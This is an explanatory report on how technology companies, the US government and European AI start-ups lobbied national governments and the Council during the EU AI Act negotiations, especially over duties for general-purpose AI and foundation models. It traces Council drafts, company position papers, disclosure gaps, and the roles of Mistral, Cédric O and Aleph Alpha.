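# Lobbying of national governments and the Council during the EU AI Act negotiations

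## How the Council negotiated the AI Act and why lobbying of it is hard to trace

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring or policing, and leaves most other uses almost free of obligations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. It needed the consent of both the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, and they adopted it in 2024. In the Council, the governments of the member states negotiate and adopt EU laws.

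While the governments negotiated, large US technology companies, European AI start-ups and the US government all tried to shape their position. The hardest dispute concerned general-purpose AI, meaning AI with many possible uses, such as the model behind a chatbot. The question was whether the law's duties should fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market, or on the deployer, the organisation that uses it for a particular purpose. Many of the papers that lobbyists sent to governments have since become public. Far less is known about whom the lobbyists met, partly because of how the Council works.

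### From presidency draft to trilogue

The Council's presidency passes to a different member state every six months. The government holding it chairs meetings and drafts the compromise texts, which gives it more control over the wording than any other government has. Portugal, Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic held it in turn while the governments worked out a common position on the AI Act. Spain held it during the decisive talks with the Parliament in late 2023.

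National officials negotiate a draft line by line in a working party. The telecommunications working party handled the AI Act. Many of these officials are attachés at their country's permanent representation, its diplomatic mission to the EU in Brussels. The Slovenian presidency's progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), lists eight working party meetings between July and mid-November 2021, and workshops for experts from the capitals. In October the presidency asked for written comments on the first 29 articles. Eighteen governments replied, and the presidency drew on their replies for its first partial compromise.

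Estonia's submission of October 2022, in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, shows what such comments can look like. It is a table with columns for the presidency's wording, Estonia's replacement and the reasons. Estonia objected to a clause that would exempt AI systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. If the clause had to stay, Estonia wanted it rewritten as a narrow exception, so that listed systems would be high-risk "unless" they met the test. The Council's final position uses "unless", but other governments may have asked for the same change, so even a close match in wording does not establish who caused it.

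A text goes from the working party to the member states' ambassadors to the EU (for the AI Act, their deputies), and then to the ministers. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contains the general approach, which is the Council's agreed position before talks with the Parliament, and dates most of these steps. The working party discussed the Czech presidency's fourth compromise on 25 October and 8 November 2022. On 18 November the ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the final version to the ministers "without any changes", so a lobbyist who waited for the ministers' meeting would have come too late. The ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December. According to the Council of the EU (2022), they unanimously supported the presidency's objectives and approach.

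The unanimity was a political achievement, as the law did not require it. Fifteen of the 27 governments can pass a law of this type if they represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so large states count for more than small ones. It takes at least four governments to block one.

The last stage is the trilogue, a series of closed negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission on the final text. The presidency speaks for all the governments and asks the ambassadors for more latitude when it wants to depart from the general approach. Before the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the Spanish presidency consulted the national delegations in the working party and informally. In a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), it then asked the ambassadors for "early feedback" on new ideas for general-purpose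 AI. In a further note in late November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), it asked more pointedly whether governments could accept an exemption for certain open-source models, which developers release for others to use and adapt.

Lobbyists can approach national officials at each of these stages. They can start with the ministry that writes a government's comments, then approach the presidency's drafters and the attaché who speaks in the working party, then the deputy ambassador before a mandate is due and, if they have the standing to get an appointment, the minister. There is evidence that companies used several of these routes. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Commission minutes of October 2021 in which Facebook "indicated it is in touch with" member states about the law, and cites an open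 letter from Microsoft to the Czech presidency. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that Google and Microsoft sent position papers to governments during the trilogues.

Permanent representations are still not easy to enter. Transparency International EU's *Transparency Regulations and Ethical Lobbying in the EU* (2026), a presentation with practical tips for lobbyists, describes the Commission and the Parliament as "far more accessible". Civil society representatives told Schyns that they had also found the Parliament more receptive than the governments. Limited access to the representations probably favours organisations with staff or members in many capitals, which can lobby governments at home.

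### General-purpose AI in successive drafts

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI, because it tied duties to the purpose a provider intended for a system. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

General-purpose AI first appeared in a Council text in November 2021, as an exemption. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the passage, under which placing a general-purpose system on the market should not, as such, "trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the law. Anyone who then gave the system a specific regulated purpose would count as its provider and take on those obligations.

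France reversed this in a draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). General-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems, or as parts of them, would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements directly, including those on risk management, data quality and technical documentation. Providers would check their own compliance. The draft exempted small and medium-sized firms and any provider that in good faith excluded high-risk uses in its instructions.

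The working party discussed the French draft on 17 May. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* independently confirms the meeting. According to the minutes that Schyns obtained, some governments welcomed the inclusion of general-purpose AI, while others insisted that it should "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission now supported including it.

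The Czech presidency proposed a compromise between the two camps. In September 2022 it kept general-purpose AI in the law but, according to Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), dropped the direct application of the high-risk requirements. The general approach of December kept this solution. Under its Article 4b, the requirements would bind providers of general-purpose AI only once an implementing act applied. This act, a set of detailed rules, would "specify and adapt" the requirements. The Commission would have to adopt it within 18 months of the law's entry into force, under the control of a committee of member states.

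Schyns calls this a decision to "kick the can down the road" by at least a year and a half. The Council of the EU's own text confirms the postponement, but it gave the Commission at most eighteen months to adopt the rules. The governments had already accepted that requirements would apply, though how demanding they would be remained open, and providers that excluded all high-risk uses could still escape them. The covering note also gives a motive unrelated to industry, which is that an implementing act would let the member states "keep the final say".

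The Parliament took a different approach. Article 28b of the position it adopted on 14 June 2023 put duties on providers of foundation models, its term for broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, these providers would have to account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

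By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing a scheme in tiers, which the Council of the EU sets out in the Spanish presidency's note of 17 October:

- Providers of all foundation models would document and evaluate their models and pass information to the firms that build on them.
- Providers of "very capable" models, which the negotiators thought of identifying by the amount of computation used in training, would in addition submit to tests by outside experts and checks by independent auditors, and would have to assess and reduce wider risks to society.
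- Providers of general-purpose systems with very many users (the note has 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, both in brackets as provisional figures) would face outside testing and risk assessment as well.

The presidency called these ideas "landing zones" and presented them without draft legal text. France, Germany and Italy were soon resisting binding rules for foundation models.

### What the disclosure rules miss

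Many of the Council's working papers on the AI Act are now public, although the Council restricts their circulation. Some, such as Estonia's comments, are on the Council's own document site, and others are on the sites of campaign groups. European Digital Rights, for example, hosts the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a restricted table of 21 governments' comments from February 2022.

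Schyns reports that Council diplomats did not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and that many member states had no public register of meetings between government and business. An anonymous EU official told Schyns that this was entirely each state's responsibility and belonged to "the hard core of its national sovereignty".

Two well-known counts of lobby meetings cover the Commission and the Parliament, but not the Council. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in the same year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. The Parliament data was collected on 12 October 2023, so it misses the end of the year. It also includes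 only meetings that members chose to register and whose title or description mentioned AI.

Both counts combine European manufacturers and trade bodies with US technology firms. They are decent evidence that business had more meetings with the Commission and the Parliament than any other group did, but they do not cover national governments. The nearest figure for the Council comes from earlier research by the same group, which Schyns cites. It found that business lobbies outnumbered trade unions and non-governmental organisations there by thirteen to one. That ratio covers lobbying of the Council in general, not lobbying on the AI Act specifically.

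Disclosure has improved somewhat since then but is still not a general duty. In December 2020 the Council agreed to join the EU's register of lobbying organisations, which the Commission and the Parliament already used, Research Professional News reported in *Government representatives in Council of the EU to use register*. Further steps by national governments are still voluntary in 2026. According to the EU Transparency Register, EU countries "may notify" its management board of transparency measures they introduce.

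Some permanent representations to the EU do publish their lobbying meetings. Denmark's announced that its ambassador and deputy ambassador would meet only registered lobbyists throughout 2025, the year of the Danish presidency, and its published list of meetings runs into 2026. The *Transparency register* of Lithuania's representation has entries up to November 2026, and the *Transparency* page of Poland's has an overview for July 2026. *EU transparency on lobbyist meetings still piecemeal*, published by EUobserver when Croatia held the presidency in early 2020, described a similar patchwork, and disclosure remains piecemeal.

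All three countries disclose only their most senior diplomats' meetings with lobbyists. If every member state had published such lists in 2022, they would have shown a lobbyist's meeting with a deputy ambassador who was about to approve the general approach, but not meetings with the working party attachés and ministry officials who did most of the work on the wording.

### The groups that gathered the documents

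Much of the public evidence of contacts with governments therefore comes from campaign groups. The most important is Corporate Europe Observatory, which published the report by Schyns and *Byte by byte*. It describes itself as a research and campaign group that works to "expose and challenge" the disproportionate influence of corporations on EU policy. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, joined it in a petition against the secrecy of trilogues. Observatoire des Multinationales, a French group that investigates large companies, worked with both on a later study of the AI Act.

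Their main tool is the freedom-of-information request, a legal demand for documents that a public body holds. Sweden, whose law gives the public an unusually broad right to official papers, proved the most useful source of Council documents. Schyns obtained Council documents through the Swedish permanent representation, obtained other papers from the Commission, and interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. For its follow-up, Corporate Europe Observatory applied to the Swedish government and published in full the lobbying papers it received. This method can reveal what companies wrote to Sweden, or to many governments at once, but not a telephone call to a ministry in Paris or Berlin.

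The groups believe that corporate influence is excessive before they begin their research, and they write to reduce it. Corporate Europe Observatory ends its account by urging the EU to learn from the exclusion of tobacco companies from lobbying. Readers can still rely on the documents and, with the limits already mentioned, on the counts, because anyone can check them. Judgements such as "defanging" are arguments and need separate support. Schyns also at one point mistakenly calls the Council the "Council of Europe", which is a separate organisation outside the EU.

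Microsoft sent governments a paper responding to the tiered scheme, dated 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported the scheme. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the company had inside knowledge of the trilogue. This is plausible, because the Spanish presidency had consulted the delegations on its "landing zones" between 4 and 12 October, according to its note. Officials from 27 governments could therefore have known of the plan by then, as could the Parliament's and the Commission's negotiators, and nothing in the paper identifies which of them talked to Microsoft.

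## What technology companies and the US government asked for in writing

The lobbying papers that have become public date mainly from two periods. In the summer and autumn of 2022, while national governments were settling the general approach, companies and the US government wanted those governments to keep the heaviest duties off providers of general-purpose AI. By the autumn of 2023, the trilogues were under way and the Parliament had committed to regulating foundation models. Some duties now looked likely, and the companies argued mostly about which models the duties should cover and how much providers should have to reveal.

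### The company papers of 2022

The French draft of May 2022 alarmed the companies that build general-purpose AI systems because it would have applied most of the high-risk requirements directly to those systems. Google responded in a paper to the Commission dated 11 July. According to Schyns, who obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request, Google wrote that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that providers would find the rules on data governance and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". It also wrote that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to providers. Although the text was the Council's, it made sense for Google to write to the Commission, which takes part in the working party's discussions and had just come to support regulating general-purpose AI.

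In an open letter to the Czech presidency that autumn, Microsoft said it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a provider that does not know a tool's purpose cannot meet requirements designed for high-risk purposes.

On 27 September ten trade associations, led by BSA, published a joint statement. Schyns notes that Microsoft created BSA, an association of software companies, in 1988. In its press release, BSA (2022) urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI, which it said would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI and damage open-source development. Bordelon (2022) reported in *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"* that the associations were objecting to the Czech proposal, which kept general-purpose AI within the scope of the AI Act.

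Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, a network of small and medium-sized technology firms, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its firms for signatures. The alliance advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for small firms. This is one person's account, without the names of the companies or the firms. In the reply Schyns quotes, BSA did not address these requests but repeated that the rules would create "disproportionate obligations" for developers and would hurt users of AI "large and small".

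Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign. Schyns treats its signature as support for those companies' cause. The network answered that it forms its positions with its member associations, and that the obligations would reach many European start-ups too. That is a fair point. A start-up that builds a general-purpose model gains from an exemption for providers, but one that buys a model from Google may have to take on those obligations.

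OpenAI wrote the most detailed of the company papers from 2022. According to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, it sent the seven-page white paper to Commission and Council officials in September. Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI did not ask them to drop the section on general-purpose AI and instead concentrated on one clause. Under that clause, in the French text of June 2022, a provider that ruled out high-risk uses lost its exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI pointed out that this rewards providers for not studying how people might misuse their systems. A provider that does study misuse acquires such reasons and loses the exemption.

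OpenAI therefore proposed to exempt providers that rule out high-risk uses, periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take "reasonable mitigation measures". The point about incentives is sound, but the exemption would have benefited OpenAI, which believed that it already qualified. The proposed wording also included no outside check on the assessments. Speaking to Perrigo, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, described the approach as "trust us to self-regulate".

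The white paper contains three further requests:

- The Parliament should abandon an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text that readers could mistake for human writing.
- Providers should be able to make safety updates without repeating the conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements.
- Drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review should not count as a high-risk use.

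OpenAI referred to Council drafts of 15 June and 15 July by date and article number, so it was following the governments' negotiations closely.

OpenAI said in a statement to Perrigo that it had provided the paper "at the request of policymakers", whom it did not name. The claim is believable. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in June 2022, and an anonymous Commission source complained to Perrigo that the employees "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Officials with that impression may well have asked for something in writing. Such a request makes the paper look less like unsolicited pressure, though being asked for a paper is also a form of access.

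### The US non-paper of autumn 2022

The US government set out its position in a non-paper, an unofficial document that a government circulates without formally committing to it. Schyns says that the US government shared it with the Czech presidency in September 2022, but EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reports that it went to officials in some capitals and the Commission in October. Both may be right if American diplomats sent it more than once. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), which quotes the passage on general-purpose AI, appeared on 24 October.

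In September, the Czech presidency dropped the direct application of the high-risk requirements. The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* still objects to the older rules and urges the presidency to reconsider them in the second part of its compromise. If the paper reached the governments only in October, it came too late to prompt the September change. However, EURACTIV reports that the US had sent EU lawmakers feedback in March with much the same ideas and wording.

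The American officials made much the same argument about general-purpose AI as the companies did. They wrote that Articles 4a and 4b placed duties on any provider whose system might be put to a high-risk use, regardless of how much control the provider had over that use. They called this "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", which is close to Google's wording in July. They wanted Articles 4b(5) and 4c removed to the extent that these would force providers to disclose trade secrets to other firms. In the French text of June, as OpenAI quoted it, Article 4c contained the exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses. If the Czech draft kept that numbering, deleting the article would have removed an exemption that OpenAI wanted to broaden, which suggests that the officials were not working from OpenAI's requests, at least on this point.

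Their other main requests were as follows:

- **Definition of AI.** The law should not cover simple software such as "hand-crafted rules-based systems", which follow instructions that people wrote and do not learn from data. The officials offered a definition from US federal rules as a model.
- **Individual risk assessment.** The AI Act lists whole categories of use as high-risk. The US preferred to assess each system for threats, vulnerabilities, the likelihood of harm and its magnitude, and wanted companies to be able to appeal.
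- **Source code.** A French draft of May 2022 had given market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, full access to the source code of high-risk systems when "necessary". The US did not ask the governments to delete this power. It asked them to define "necessary", to say who decides, and to give the code's owner a hearing and a right to object.
- **The AI Board.** The law would set up a board of national authorities. The US wanted "like-minded international partners" to have a place at least in its sub-group of stakeholders, and said that it would itself welcome a chance to contribute.

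The non-paper's passages on general-purpose AI and on the definition fit Schyns's description of its concerns as Silicon Valley's lobbying priorities, but much of the rest concerns the US government itself. In the first pages, on police and border cooperation, the officials warned that American agencies "will likely stop sharing" with European partners if they might have to reveal sensitive methods to EU regulators. The officials also objected to a reference to "digital sovereignty" in the article on technical standards because they feared it would shut out non-European products.

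The US also wanted the list of high-risk uses to say that a system on it is high-risk "unless excluded" by Article 6. Estonia had a similar idea the same autumn, and either government could have borrowed it from the other or thought of it independently.

### Who should carry the duties

The companies and the US government both reasoned that the danger of a language model depends on its use. The same model can translate a menu or rank job applicants, and the second use is the dangerous one. OpenAI said it would not support a customer that used GPT-3, its language model at the time, to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one that used it to suggest wording for a job advertisement. The high-risk requirements assume that a provider knows its system's purpose and can manage the risks of that purpose. According to this argument, if the provider does not know the purpose, the duties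 should fall on whoever puts the model to a high-risk use. Morrison (2022), in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'*, quotes a milder version from Matteo Quattrocchi of BSA, who wanted the law to assign the obligations to those best placed to handle them.

Small deployers are often badly placed to handle a model's risks. A firm that buys a model to screen applicants has not seen the training data and usually cannot retrain the model. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* objects that some risks are inherent in the model itself, so rules aimed only at its applications would oblige small firms to fix flaws that the developer had built in, which some could not do. Schyns adds that few small companies will ever develop a model from scratch, so most of them would be in the deployer's position.

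How much a provider can know about later uses of its model depends on how it distributes the model. The US officials wrote that suppliers "may have limited visibility" of these uses. But OpenAI told EU officials that it offered GPT-3 through an online interface because this let it review sign-ups, oversee use and stop repeated abuse. A provider that distributes its model this way can learn a good deal about what its customers are doing. The US officials' argument is much stronger for models that anyone can download, because developers soon become unable to follow how those models are used.

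The law could also split the work, so that the provider tests the model and passes on what it knows, and the deployer assesses the particular use. The tiered scheme of October 2023 relied partly on this split. But a deployer can do its share only if the provider has to hand over the necessary information, and the opponents of provider duties were reluctant to accept such a requirement. Digital Europe, a technology trade association, wanted the parties to be free to settle their responsibilities by contract, but a small customer has little bargaining power in such negotiations. The US government resisted compulsory disclosure of trade secrets. Giving deployers the duties without the information would be hard to defend, and this seems the weakest part of the case for sparing providers.

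### The trilogue papers of 2023

The argument over responsibility continued into the trilogues. In June 2023 the employers' federation Polish Confederation Lewiatan called for a new balance of responsibility between developers and deployers and for protection of source code (*EU AI Act*, 2023). In August the US government sent European policymakers a second non-paper, this time with "suggested edits". Politico reported on it, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes one of the edits, which would have required the experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" rather than fully independent.

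In early September Google wrote to governments that the law should cover only "the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". This would have kept the old principle of regulating uses, since even a very capable model would not be covered until somebody put it to a high-risk use. Microsoft preferred the Parliament's approach because it thought the Council's would class many harmless systems as high-risk. But it asked the governments to remove the Parliament's references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company does not place on the market.

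Corporate Europe Observatory also compares the companies' requests on three other points. On copyright, Microsoft called the summary of training material that the Parliament wanted "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta, the owner of Facebook, thought the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. On energy, Microsoft wanted providers to report on "energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact", and Google and Meta also objected to the Parliament's wording. On transparency towards users, Microsoft wanted the duties to apply only to "image, audio and video" and Google only to "deep fakes". Both versions leave out text, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that many chatbots would not have been covered.

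Meta sent governments the longest submission, a 134-page table modelled on the trilogue negotiators' working document. Three of its four columns gave the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The fourth, where the negotiators would enter their agreement, contained "Meta's suggestion", with new wording and reasons for dozens of articles and sub-articles. An attaché with little time could have copied text from the table straight into a government's comments. Corporate Europe Observatory remarks that civil society groups, with far smaller budgets, struggle to produce anything comparable.

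Trade associations also wrote to the Council and the Parliament. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports a joint letter of 29 September, signed by BSA and others, which asked the negotiators to focus on high-risk uses and to impose no strict requirements on general-purpose systems. In the letter, published by DOT Europe as *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), the associations say they represent developers, deployers and users, although these groups had opposing interests in the central dispute.

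The large companies disagreed about separate rules for advanced models. By mid-October, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, as long as the law did not regulate the others. A couple of days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, comparing it to regulating the details of a car's production instead of crash-testing the car. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the Parliament's separate category of foundation models.

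Microsoft was offering to accept duties on its own strongest models if all the rest were exempt. The Future Society, a research organisation, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top category, among them Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. BSA, the association Microsoft had founded, took a harder line on at least copyright. With five other associations, it signed DOT Europe's *AI Act*, a late statement that opposed new copyright duties on the ground that nobody had assessed their impact.

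### Microsoft's paper of 13 October 2023

Microsoft made this offer in an "updated position" dated 13 October, asking for a law "focusing only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the tiered scheme, which depends on the scheme having stayed secret until 17 October.

The core of the idea was public two weeks earlier. On 3 October, Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relayed a report by the news service Contexte on the trilogue then in progress. The Commission had proposed orally that all foundation models should follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and that models with significant impact should face further duties such as third-party audits. A source suggested that size might separate the two tiers, and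 the governments were to hear of the option on 6 October. Microsoft could have drawn on that page, which appeared ten days before its sentence. Google had already used the phrase "the most capable foundation models" in early September.

Microsoft may still have known more than the press did, since the Spanish presidency had by then consulted the national delegations. In a Council note of 17 October, the presidency suggested a threshold based on the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft's word "anticipated" could reflect that. But one word is weak evidence, and Corporate Europe Observatory quotes nothing from Microsoft's paper that was missing from the public reports, such as the provisional threshold of 10,000 business users.

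Leaks were common. Gulf News reported on the tiered plan, citing people familiar with the talks who asked not to be named. On 24 October, a week after the presidency's restricted note, an industry group and three companies openly summarised the note's three tiers in European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Microsoft probably had good sources, as did many others. Knowing the plan early would have helped it write to governments in time for the trilogue, but does not imply that it helped shape the plan.

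### Who received the papers

The papers are good evidence of what the companies and the US government wanted, and usually of when, but weaker evidence of who received them. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Google, Microsoft and Meta papers of 2023 went to member states, but the public copies are Sweden's, and other governments may have received different versions. The public copy of OpenAI's white paper has a Commission registration stamp of 11 May 2023, eight months after OpenAI provided the paper, so the stamp does not show when it was delivered. The evidence that Council officials received it is Perrigo's reporting.

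Even a known delivery date does not show whether an official read a paper, already agreed with it, or changed a draft because of it. Answering that would require the officials' own records, such as meeting notes or internal comments on a draft. One such record exists for OpenAI. Commission officials wrote in their note of the June 2022 meeting that the company was worried about general-purpose systems being classed as high-risk. The note shows that they were aware of the concern, but not what they did about it. No comparable note from a national government accompanies any of these papers.

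## Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and the governments of France and Germany

The public evidence of lobbying by Mistral AI of Paris and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg consists mainly of meetings. In 2023, both start-ups trained their own language models and had access to their countries' leaders. That November, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concludes that the two start-ups' lobbying "tipped the scales".

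### Aleph Alpha in Berlin

Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, the ministers' deputies. Corporate Europe Observatory, drawing on research by LobbyControl, names Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economics minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing among those the company met. In August, the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet retreat at Meseberg, a government guest house outside Berlin, where he met the entire government.

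It is less clear what they discussed, and some of the twelve meetings may have had little to do with the AI Act. Aleph Alpha's entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), does not list meetings but gives two subjects: the AI Act together with the government's AI strategy, and support for start-ups. The company made the entry on 17 August 2023, about two months after the meetings began, and named five employees as lobbyists.

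LobbyControl obtained the company's lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company insists in them that the law should regulate the applications of AI models, not the models themselves, and the German government then "picked up" this point.

The government certainly held a similar view by the autumn. On 25 October 2023 the economics ministry answered a parliamentary question on the government's behalf, in the Bundestag's *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*. It wrote that regulation should start "primarily" with the application, because the AI Act is a product law based on risk and the risks of these systems become real only in use. It added that duties on general-purpose AI had to be foreseeable, proportionate and feasible. The government welcomed transparency about training data in principle, as long as providers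 could reasonably comply and keep legitimate secrets, but it opposed requiring them to give independent researchers technical access to generative models.

German officials also sought out Aleph Alpha. A government briefing for a round table on AI, available on the German freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat, warned that firms relying on foreign models would find it hard to change supplier and that German-trained specialists might emigrate. It named Aleph Alpha's Luminous as one of the relatively successful large German models. In a companion paper, the economics ministry (BMWK) recommended inviting Aleph Alpha and other start-ups alongside executives from ten of Germany's largest listed companies. The ministry wanted a German AI industry, so it had its own reasons to meet Aleph Alpha, one of the few German firms building large models.

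### Mistral and Cédric O in Paris

Mistral was founded on 28 April 2023, according to sworn testimony by its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). It was less than two months old when the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that the company opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer and put Cédric O, a former French minister, in charge of EU relations.

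President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Afterwards Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter that he had never before given his opinion and then, within a week, heard "the highest instance of the state" announce something that drew on it. No other participant is on record as describing the effect of such access so directly. But the passage that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes does not identify the advice or the announcement, and Polu was speaking for himself, not for Mistral. He may also have overestimated his influence on a decision that was already being made.

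Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne's advisory committee on generative AI gave Mistral another channel to the government. Mensch and O were members, as were representatives of Renault, Dassault Systèmes and the American companies Meta and Google.

The chairman of the inquiry outlined O's career at O's sworn hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017, and was secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that the shares earned him €23 million, but does not specify whether this was a paper gain or money he received.

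Former French ministers need clearance from the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) before they take paid work in business within three years of leaving office. O asked for it when he set up his consultancy. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) granted it on these main conditions:

- He could not work for, advise or buy into a company if, in the preceding three years, he had supervised it as a minister, contracted with it, or proposed or advised on official decisions about its operations. The ban extended to certain closely linked companies.
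- Until 20 May 2025 he could not work for or lobby the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs.
- He could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or his own former staff and certain other ministerial advisers who still held public posts. This ban ran for three years from the end of his work with each of them.

Corporate Europe Observatory misstates the first condition when it writes that O could not own shares in technology companies. The ban covered companies he had dealt with in office, and Mistral did not exist until eleven months after he left. The authority, HATVP, only "suggested" that he consult it before taking a stake in any digital company. But it applied the rule strictly where it found past dealings. Its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) stopped him from joining the board of Atos,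 an IT group, because his office had given opinions on state subsidies for the company.

The lobbying ban limited O's work for Mistral by barring him from lobbying the economics ministry and any minister who had been a colleague. He could still lobby in Brussels, and the ban did not mention the president, who is not formally a member of the French government. Corporate Europe Observatory says that O "has the ear of the French President" and had an "outsized role" in shaping the French position, but it documents no approach by him to a ministry or person covered by the ban.

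French senators nevertheless criticised O's conflict of interest. In June 2024 the authority confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). The outcome is unclear. That September, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) cleared his next company, in education, on similar conditions and did not mention Mistral. In a transcript from the National Assembly's law committee, a questioner says that some of the authority's decisions may have seemed "too permissive" and cites a former digital minister who became a shareholder.

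At his hearing in May 2026, O denied that he had changed sides, testifying that his positions had not changed "by one iota". He said he had always thought Europe too afraid of innovation, and that the original AI Act was balanced because it regulated uses. He objected to later rules that applied to the technology itself above a certain level of computing power. He said these rules were no problem for a company with as much money as Mistral but would burden small ones.

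O's record fits this account only in part. As secretary of state he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American one. The French presidency's draft of 13 May 2022, a week before he left office, included duties for providers of general-purpose AI. But it exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses, so someone who wanted to regulate only uses could have defended it, and his personal part in it is unknown. O also testified that the provisions he objected to were added to the law in September 2023. The Parliament had already adopted its duties for foundation models in June, though he may have meant the threshold based on computing power, which the negotiators took up in the autumn.

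### From the open letter to the joint paper

O was already campaigning in June. He initiated an open letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture capital fund La Famiglia. The letter, which 150 European companies published at the end of that month, claimed that the AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". It gave Mistral's cause the support of established industry, which had far more influence with governments than a company with about twenty employees.

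The dispute in the Council peaked in the autumn. On 24 October the trilogue considered the tiered scheme. Six days later the economics ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome, where they and their officials discussed industrial cooperation on AI with technology companies. Afterwards Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Corporate Europe Observatory says he sounded "like a tech spokesperson", but his ministry had told the Bundestag much the same before the meeting.

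EURACTIV reported that officials from the three countries opposed any binding rules for foundation models in the working party on 9 November, and that talks on the subject stalled. It also reported that O was leading Mistral's lobbying, arguing that the law could kill the company.

About ten days later EURACTIV published the contents of a joint non-paper by the three governments. It rejected the two tiers and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a short technical description of the model's capabilities, its limits and how the developer tested it. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but might add them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes, and only after studying the likely effects.

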